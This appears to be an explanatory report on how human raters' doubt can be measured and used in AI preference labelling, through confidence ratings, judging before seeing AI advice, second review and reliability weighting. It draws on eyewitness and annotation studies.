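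### Confidence in every option

A yes-or-no verdict hides how strong the evidence seemed. Researchers who study eyewitnesses have the same problem with police line-ups, which show a suspect among similar-looking people known to be innocent. *A perceptual scaling approach to eyewitness identification* (Gepshtein, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the witness's answer depends on both how well a face matches the witness's memory and how good a match the witness requires before picking anyone.

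*Identifying the bad guy in a lineup using confidence judgments* (Brewer, Weber and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which witnesses had little time to rate their confidence that each face was the culprit's. An algorithm turned the pattern of ratings into a verdict. For example, ratings of 90, 20, 10, 10, 0 and 0 suggest that the witness recognised the first face, while 40, 40, 30, 30, 20 and 20 suggest that the witness recognised nobody. Verdicts were 24% to 66% more accurate than with a traditional line-up that showed the faces one at a time. They were very accurate when the highest rating was far above the next one.

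The algorithm used the cut-offs that best separated right from wrong decisions, which can make a method look better than it is if the same data are used to set the cut-offs and test the method. Sauer, Brewer and Weber (2012), in *Using confidence ratings to identify a target among foils*, checked for this by re-analysing two experiments from 2008. Even without cut-offs fitted to those data, confidence ratings still beat ordinary decisions.

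Later results have been less encouraging. Bruer, Fitzgerald and colleagues tested 516 children aged 6 to 13 and found that confidence ratings were only as accurate as ordinary decisions. Colloff, Wilson and Flowe (2021), in *Legal System v. Eyewitness*, objected that nobody had properly compared the method with the usual American line-up, which shows all the faces at once. They also used data from a 2020 study of 1,669 adults and 273 children to see how well the ratings separated guilty suspects from innocent ones. The AUC was 0.65 for the rating of the suspect's face alone and 0.66 when they added the average rating of the other faces.

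Yilmaz (2024), in *The Psychology of Lineup Rejections in Eyewitness Identification*, lists a later test of the method by Yilmaz, Wilson and Wixted. According to its title, rating every face "increases information and reduces discriminability", meaning that witnesses told the police more but were worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Colloff and colleagues had suggested that this might happen because witnesses who rate faces one by one stop comparing them, and the comparison is useful. A developer would therefore do better to keep the choice between two answers and add a confidence question than to replace the choice with separate ratings.

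Line-up research also suggests asking raters about specific parts of an answer. Confidence is a good guide to accuracy when a witness picks someone, but usually a poor one when the witness rejects the whole line-up. Approving a long AI answer resembles rejecting a line-up, because the rater is reporting that nothing in the answer looked wrong. In one of Yilmaz's experiments, witnesses who had rejected a line-up saw the suspect's face alone and rated how sure they were that this person was not the culprit. High-confidence rejections became more common and more accurate.

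For a rater, the equivalent would be asking "How sure are you that 1900 was a leap year?" instead of "How sure are you about this answer?" But a developer would have to guess which claim to ask about, whereas the police know which face belongs to the suspect.

Stated confidence can also be used alongside response time. In eyewitness line-ups, correct identifications tend to be faster than false ones, and *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* recommends using both measures together.

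### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A form can also ask for a person's own view before the AI's view can change it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios, including one about a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. For each scenario, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched an expert panel's.

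One group of 80 recorded an answer, saw an AI recommendation and answered again. Another group of 80 saw the recommendation first, and the rest worked without AI. Half the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Outcome | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

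Judging first greatly reduced the harm from misleading advice. It did no detectable harm when the advice was good, although the margin of error allows for anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. The experiment can't show why it worked, because people who judged first both had to think through the scenario unaided and had an answer to defend.

A recorded first answer shows when someone has given up a correct view, which an ordinary label would lose. This happened on 10.3% of the trials with misleading advice and accounts for about a fifth of that group's errors on those trials. But on trials with good advice, people changed a wrong answer to a right one 19.5% of the time, nearly twice as often. A developer could reasonably send changed answers to a second rater, but restoring all the first answers would do harm.

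Yan's confidence ratings also help show whether doubt survives wrong advice. On the misleading trials, average confidence in right answers was 76.7% both for people who judged first and for those who saw the advice first. Average confidence in wrong answers was 63.3% and 64.8%, respectively. Judging from the published accuracy scores, ratings varied by about 12 points around these averages. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the AUCs are roughly 0.78 for those who judged first and 0.75 for those who saw the advice first, compared with about 0.64 in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment.

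Some of this doubt almost certainly belonged to people who accepted the AI's mistake. In the group that saw the advice first, three quarters of the wrong answers were complete copies of it. If the people who copied it had been as confident as those who answered correctly, confidence in the other wrong answers would have had to average about 30%, which is implausibly low. This is better evidence of suppressed doubt than the earlier advice experiments provided. It isn't conclusive, because stronger students may have been both more accurate and more confident, whatever they thought of a particular recommendation.

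### When the AI speaks up only to disagree

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried a version in which people saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their own. The 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Each person judged 40 pairs with only contradicting verdicts shown, 40 with the AI's verdict visible from the start, and 40 without AI.

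The published percentages imply these counts for the pairs that people judged first:

| AI's verdict | First decision | Pairs | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,844 | 2,844 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 338 | 200 | 138 |
| Wrong | Right | 192 | 161 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 66 | 0 | 66 |

When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first decision, people kept that decision 83.85% of the time. They also kept 40.83% of their wrong decisions when the AI rightly contradicted them. Their final decisions were right on 93.17% of pairs, which was not significantly better than when they saw the AI's verdict from the start.

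The high survival rate leaves out the pairs on which the person and the AI made the same mistake. They did so on 25.58% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, and the AI's verdict then gave the person no reason to reconsider. Over all the pairs that the AI got wrong, people who judged first were right 62% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the verdict from the start. Kokje and colleagues report that judging first does better once they exclude the shared mistakes, but this removes 66 errors from the judge-first group and none from the other.

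Yan found the opposite, perhaps because half of the advice in that experiment was wrong. When an AI is right more than nine times in ten, its disagreement is usually a good reason to switch, and people who had been right sometimes switched too. The face experiment also had only three wrong verdicts per person in each condition, so the comparison is rough.

The contradictions themselves are a good sign of where errors are likely. They occurred on only 15% of pairs but preceded 169 of the 235 final errors (72%), and they predict a wrong final decision with an AUC of about 0.80. This signal works even if the person feels no doubt, but it requires an AI that is usually right and makes different mistakes from the person. A reward model trained on the same raters' labels might well share their mistakes.

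In another of the team's experiments, 77 people saw the AI's verdict on every pair and could press a key to see how similar the AI judged the faces to be. Pressing the key is a mild way of expressing doubt. They pressed it for 19.9% of wrong verdicts and 12.0% of right ones, so key presses detected wrong verdicts with an AUC of only 0.54.

On short factual questions, raters could give their own answer before reading the two they are comparing. A rater asked whether 1900 was a leap year might write "no, something about centuries", and that doubt would stay on record even if the rater then chose the fluent answer. Writing their own proof or holiday plan before every comparison would take raters far too long.

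### An early attempt to warn people who hesitated

A program can also wait for signs of hesitation before asking. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, 2018) tested a simple version of this with software engineering students. The students checked a computer-generated list of links between documents describing a program, such as its requirements and design. In earlier work, people had tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed a decision, so the researchers added a pop-up that appeared in either case and warned that this behaviour could lead to an error.

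Nine students worked with the warnings and five without. Those with warnings ended up with 96% of the true links, compared with 77.6% for the others. Of the links they kept, 15.6% were true, compared with 8.3% for the others. They took 82 minutes on average, while the others took 75.

This is very weak evidence. The groups started equal in size, but many more people in the group without warnings failed to finish. Nobody counted how often the warnings appeared. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Everyone started with the same list, and the group without warnings reportedly gained more true links but finished with a smaller share of true links.

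The warnings were also meant to do nearly the opposite of recovering doubt. Chitre and colleagues wanted to curb slow second thoughts because they suspected these caused errors. A rater told that slow decisions are often wrong may drop a justified suspicion just to get on with the work. A prompt such as "Did anything in this answer seem wrong?" would use the same trigger to collect the suspicion instead. The 2018 study didn't test that wording.

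### Does asking change the answer?

Asking people to put a number on their confidence may create doubt by prompting them to look for reasons to be unsure. One rating can also influence the next. Colloff and colleagues describe an experiment in which witnesses rated six faces one at a time, from −100 (certainly not the culprit) to +100 (certainly the culprit). Once witnesses had identified someone, they were more certain that later faces were not the culprit's. Similarly, a rater who has just called answer A 95% likely to be correct might mark down a contradictory answer B mainly to be consistent.

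Asking raters about their doubt is less of a problem if it lowers everyone's confidence by the same amount, because the ranking of right and wrong labels by confidence would stay the same. It would be more serious if careful raters began to invent objections to correct answers. A developer could test for this by asking a random half of the raters about their doubt and comparing how often each half chooses correctly on pairs with known errors.

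Asking raters for their confidence may instead encourage them to guess, as Marcoccia and colleagues suspected of their own confidence question. If so, a form with both a confidence scale and a "cannot judge" button may get fewer skips than one with the button alone. The guesses do little damage as long as the low confidence ratings stay attached to them, but the damage is real if the developer later discards the ratings and keeps the choices.

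Adding a "cannot judge" button changes the answers raters give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey dramatically shifts the distribution of answers. Some people who choose it would otherwise have guessed, but others may have had a weak but useful opinion. When raters are paid per question, as is usual, pressing the button is also the fastest way to earn money. Shah and Zhou's doubling rule discourages this, because a rater who skipped every question would earn only 10 of a possible 80 cents.

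Stated confidence is noisy even when people are honest. Shah and Zhou assume in their proofs that workers know exactly how confident they are, but they admit that real workers know this only roughly, so they recommend a few verbal levels, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", over exact percentages. People also tend to overstate their confidence. The trainee teachers who saw misleading advice first were 69% confident on average but right 37% of the time. Stated confidence can still help to rank labels.

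### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

All of these methods assume that the rater has a view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion on what they are rating but readily rate it anyway. Their evidence comes from two public datasets in which people gave scores out of 100, rating AI answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms. The researchers paired ratings that the same person gave to similar items, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.91% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.66% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

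The second figure overstates the problem, because more than half of the PluriHarms ratings came from pairs of requests that differed in meaning. When the requests meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. Some gaps were far larger, and one person scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 inconsistent cases in which both the prompt and the answer were identical, and sorted them by likely cause:

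| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| A preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| A slip or misunderstanding | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer about the leader of an insurrection got 63 and 85 |

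The 25 cases are 57% of these inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The causes are the researchers' interpretation, and a careless click could explain the greeting's scores just as well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but those checks screen out only the most careless raters, not occasional lapses.

When the researchers removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half had given harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their ratings did not cancel out. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could by itself explain some of the link between consistency and high scores. The researchers leave open whether removing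 the less consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the different causes of noise in ratings need different remedies. They are answering a common defence of current practice, that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, for instance by giving each rater a separate reliability. If a preference depends on the wording, the developer can vary the wording and learn something from the average. If no preference exists, more ratings of the same greeting won't reveal one. Asking about confidence won't either, because a rater who has no preference but gives the greeting 50 and adds "70% sure" has chosen both numbers arbitrarily.

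The argument is much weaker for factual errors. Whether 1900 was a leap year doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a rater's doubt about it can be right or wrong even if the rater has never thought about the question. This is another reason to ask separately whether an answer is correct and which answer the rater prefers. Repeating a small share of the preference comparisons a few days later would show how often raters have a preference to report.

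## Using doubt signals in training and review

A developer who has recorded raters' doubt, by asking about it or by tracking how they read, can give doubtful labels less weight in training, replace them with probabilities, or send them to a second reviewer. Giving them less weight makes sense if they are wrong more often than other labels. Replacing them with probabilities also requires knowing how often they are wrong, and sending them for review requires a reviewer who will judge better than the first rater did.

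### Lower weights and soft labels

The gap between a label and the reward model's prediction determines how strongly the label changes the scores. If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts 0.5, so the gap for a label of 1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A developer can reduce the label's effect to 0.1 by giving it a weight of 0.2. Replacing the label with a *soft label*, a probability such as 0.6, has the same effect when the scores are equal, because 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

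As training continues, the soft label stops increasing the chosen answer's lead once it reaches 0.41 points, where the reward model gives that answer a 60% chance of being preferred. The label with the reduced weight keeps increasing the lead, but by less and less.

In the leap-year example, the full label gave the wrong answer a push of 0.73. A soft label of 0.6 would reduce the push to 0.33, and a weight of 0.2 would reduce it to 0.15, but both would still move the scores the wrong way. A weight can't reverse a label, and neither can the losses based on response time. A soft label below 0.27 would reverse this one, but a developer would need strong evidence against the rater's choice to set it that low.

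Most soft labels in current use come from sources other than one rater's doubt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of raters who preferred an answer. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists other methods, such as asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities.

When each pair has only one label, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains an AI judge to state a probability and penalises it by the squared gap between that probability and the label. If 75% of similar pairs are labelled 1, the average penalty is 0.19 for always stating 0.75 and 0.25 for always stating either 0.5 or 1. The judge therefore minimises its average penalty by stating the true share of pairs labelled 1.

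A developer could convert doubt signals into probabilities in the same way, but only with labels that someone has checked. Raters' unchecked choices would teach the system how often people pick an answer, not how often they are right. Precise estimates also require checking many labels. If labels at a given level of doubt are right 75% of the time, checking 30 of them gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and checking 200 gives about 6.

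### Second review of 1,000 labels

This example uses invented numbers to compare reviewing flagged labels with reviewing labels at random. Of 1,000 labels, 100 are wrong. A doubt signal flags 60% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, or 60 wrong labels and 180 right ones. A second reviewer checks these 240 labels, corrects 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. That corrects 48 labels and introduces 9 errors, leaving 61 wrong labels. If the reviewer had checked 240 labels at random, about 24 of them would have been wrong, and about 92 wrong labels would have remained in the full set.

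These figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.78 if the signal follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong labels. The table shows results for weaker signals, with the number of reviews held at 240.

| AUC of the signal | Wrong labels among the 240 | Wrong labels left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 60 | 61 |
| 0.70 | 48 | 71 |
| 0.64 | 40 | 78 |
| 0.54 | 28 | 88 |
| 0.50 (chance) | 24 | 92 |

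Stated confidence achieved an AUC of roughly 0.64 in the puzzle experiment with a chatbot. Path length predicted disagreement in PreferRead with an AUC of only 0.54, and a signal at that level would save only about four more labels than a random check.

Review can also do harm, because this reviewer would spoil more labels than they fix if fewer than about 6% of the reviewed labels are wrong. The reviewer should probably judge the pair without seeing the first rater's choice, since the trainee teachers who saw misleading advice before judging often copied it.

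With the same invented numbers, flagged labels are right 75% of the time and the rest about 95% of the time, so their soft labels would be 0.75 and about 0.95. Both values are above 0.5, so no label would change direction, and of the three methods only the review corrects individual mistakes.

### Weighting inconsistent human labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combined reliability estimates with weights. Their method works on pairs that several people have rated:

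1. Estimate which answer is better in each pair, or whether they tie.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these estimates to work out how reliable the rater is.
3. Estimate the better answers again, trusting reliable raters more, and repeat until the results settle.
4. Drop the pairs that come out as ties, and weight the others by how strongly the reliable raters agree.

The weights don't vary much. In the version used for the main results, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a pair on which three equally reliable raters outvote a fourth gets 0.59, and no pair gets less than 0.5.

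The researchers tested the method on MultiPref and one other dataset, using two small language models. The table gives results for one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation. The figures are the percentages of comparisons it won against older GPT-4 models on two public benchmarks.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
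|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary vote, least confident labels removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Weights without reliability estimates | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Reliability estimates without weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full method | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Weighting alone did no better than an ordinary vote. Most of the improvement came from the reliability estimates, and adding weights to them gained about another point. Using these estimates, the researchers also excluded 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under an ordinary vote, so part of the benefit may come from training on fewer disputed pairs.

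The second row of the table shows the results of testing raters' stated doubt directly, which is possible because MultiPref includes their confidence ratings. Removing the least confident labels raised two scores slightly and lowered the third. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

Because the estimated answers come from the raters themselves, the method would rate the few people who resist a common mistake as unreliable.

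Weights can also come from a model instead of the raters. In one example from *RE-PO*, the prompt asked for a single number, and the preferred answer gave the right number followed by a lot of irrelevant and partly false material. The method gave that label a weight of about 0.037, so it hardly counted. This approach doesn't require any rater to have hesitated, but the model can only detect such a label if it has learned from the other labels that answers like this are worse.

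### Sending labels from an AI to people

Researchers have also tested routing in which an AI judges first and people check the cases it is unsure about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI with a search engine judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that matched the most common one. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, a majority vote of human raters replaced the AI's verdict.

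| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people on the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where the AI was unsure, so the combination was more accurate than either alone. Without assistance, the gain was about 30 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the result a little.

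Some of the further gain from showing evidence may be due to practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters working without help scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and showing them evidence no longer made a significant difference.

The system used the AI's doubt but discarded the raters'. Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged this answer and the analysis counted it as a mistake. The system could instead have sent sentences that received this answer to an expert.

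In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find likely labelling mistakes. GPT-4o labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on those labels. They treated a label as suspect if the reward model scored the preferred answer only slightly higher than the other, or no higher. They flipped the labels that conflicted most strongly with the scores, sent other suspect labels to people, and retrained the reward model on the corrected data.

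On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. On the first dataset, each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as one placed at random, and on the second, about 5 times as much.

These gains depended on leaving doubtful AI labels out of training and repeating each human label several times, as well as on choosing the right labels to correct. Without the first two steps, five rounds of corrections on the first dataset raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. A few hundred corrections can have little effect when mixed with many thousands of uncorrected labels, so developers who pay for second reviews may need to give the reviewed labels extra weight.

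Accuracy here means agreement with human preferences, so any errors in the reference labels count as correct.

### Test questions with known answers

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that planted test questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They propose using a reward model to find pairs with an obvious winner.

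They tested this on 90 online workers, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were test questions, and workers earned a bonus for getting both right. For half the workers, the test questions were ordinary pairs that a reward model had labeled with more than 99.99% confidence. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other pairs, passed the test | Accuracy on the other pairs, failed the test |
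|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Ordinary pairs separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, but that difference could easily be chance, since each group had 45 workers and each worker rated seven other pairs. Even the larger gap of 11 points is less than one question in seven.

Passing such a test is little evidence that any particular label is right, because a careful rater can recognise an obviously unsafe answer and still believe a persuasive mistake. Pairs that a reward model ranks with near certainty are also unlikely to include the mistakes that both people and models miss. Testing whether doubt reveals those mistakes would cost more, because experts would have to write or collect subtle examples.

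### Practice, fatigue and strain

Raters' behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the answer they are judging. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that people who label tweets speed up early in a session, and treats roughly the first 25 tweets as a separate phase. A system that flagged a rater's slowest labels would flag many from this warm-up period, even if the rater had no doubts. Comparing the time spent on each label with the times for its immediate neighbours would help, but comparing it with the whole session would not prevent the problem.

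If tired raters stop deliberating, they may show little hesitation when their labels are least reliable. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that students labelling tweets in Setswana gave more runs of five or more identical labels in the batches where agreement fell fastest.

Strain might also change what raters prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress or see distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. This is a hypothesis, as they have no data from raters, but they use made-up numbers to show why it could matter. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer, raters overall will choose it 3 percentage points more often. If the two answers were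 otherwise evenly matched, the reward model would then score the supportive one 0.12 points higher.

Hiring more raters would not remove this lead, because the strain pushes everyone's choices in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make raters' judgements less independent. If judgements had a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 raters, 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

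A second review would not help much if the reviewer worked under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift during a session or after a run of sensitive prompts, while accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the AI model. Developers could run the same check on doubt signals. If raters hesitate more after distressing material, even on easy, unrelated pairs, the cause is more likely their state than the answers.

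### Pay and privacy

Raters may change their behaviour once they know a measurement affects their pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues model this mathematically for bonuses based on test questions. If a rater's effort were fixed, adding test questions would quickly make the pass-or-fail result almost certain. But a rater who expects to pass comfortably can work less and still get the bonus, so their expected score drifts towards the pass mark, where the result remains uncertain. In the model, going from 100 test questions to 400 reduces the variance of the result by only a little more than half.

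Raters could manipulate a doubt signal much more easily than their scores on test questions, because looking confident takes no work. They would have a reason to click sooner and report more confidence if hesitation led to unpaid rechecks, and a reason to wait if flagged pairs earned extra money. In the 1,000-label example, if such behaviour lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.54, 88 wrong labels would remain after review instead of 61. Developers could avoid rewarding either behaviour by paying the same whether or not a label is flagged.

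Keeping the rule secret would also make it harder to manipulate, but raters should know what they are agreeing to. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) told 32 participants that the study recorded mouse movements and skin conductance, which changes with arousal, but did not tell them how the system used these data to decide when to offer AI help.

The participants answered 62% of general-knowledge questions correctly when the system adjusted its threshold for offering help according to their results, and 55% when it adjusted the threshold at random. The 21-point gain reported in the paper's abstract is relative to an initial round without help. The system's predictions matched participants' own reports of whether they needed help only 61% of the time. To adjust its threshold, the system also used the correct answers, which aren't available in ordinary rating work.

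Attaching electrodes to raters' fingers is cumbersome for such a small gain. Recording gaze with a webcam is less cumbersome but puts a camera in the rater's home or office. Detailed records could also reveal things unrelated to the task, such as a rater's reading difficulties, tiredness or reaction to distressing material, and an employer could use the records to judge the rater.

Most of these signals are more accurate when the developer compares each rater with their own usual behaviour, which makes it hard to keep raters anonymous. A developer can still limit what data leaves the rater's computer. The help system, for example, sent its server a summary of the mouse movements for each question, with counts of pauses and changes of direction, instead of the full path. Asking raters how confident they are collects less personal data than any of these recordings, and raters can see exactly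 what they are disclosing.

### Hard labels that are right

Raters often hesitate over difficult pairs and then choose correctly. In the 1,000-label example, discarding every flagged label would remove 60 wrong labels and 180 right ones. The error rate would fall from 10% to about 5%, but the dataset would lose a fifth of its correct labels, probably including many for the hardest pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly warns that removing inconsistent ratings "may discard valid signal along with noise".

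Some developers deliberately keep the hard cases. For *R3* (2025), a family of reward models, the researchers first removed examples on which a model's score differed from the known correct one, leaving about 14,000. They then removed every example that their smallest model got right five times out of five, leaving about 4,000. A filter based on doubt would tend to keep the easy examples they removed. They could keep the hard ones because they had correct scores to check against.

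*From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025) relabels uncertain examples instead of discarding them. An AI model judges each one about ten times, and if the majority is clear enough, its verdict replaces the original label. For human labels, the equivalent is a second review, which costs more than filtering out the difficult pairs but keeps them in the data.

### Persuasive answers that leave no doubt

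All three uses work worst when a wrong answer has convinced the rater. Suppose that, in the example, raters half-noticed the errors behind 50 of the 100 wrong labels and never noticed the other 50. The signal still flags 60% of the half-noticed errors, but only 20% of the unnoticed ones, the same rate as for right labels. The same reviewer would then leave 77 wrong labels: 26 from half-noticed errors, 42 from unnoticed ones, and 9 that the reviewer introduced. The reviewer would probably also fix fewer than 80% of the flagged unnoticed errors, since an answer that convinced the rater may well convince the reviewer too.

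Giving flagged labels less weight would make the imbalance worse. If a developer halved their weight, 80% of the unnoticed errors would keep their full weight, compared with 40% of the half-noticed ones. The developer could find some of the unnoticed errors by also sending a random sample of confident labels for review.

The material shown to reviewers also affects their accuracy. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the AI's verdict and reasoning, the raters became significantly worse at judging sentences that the AI had got wrong. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and left it about the same where the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed. For the leap-year label, an encyclopaedia page would probably help a reviewer more than another fluent explanation.
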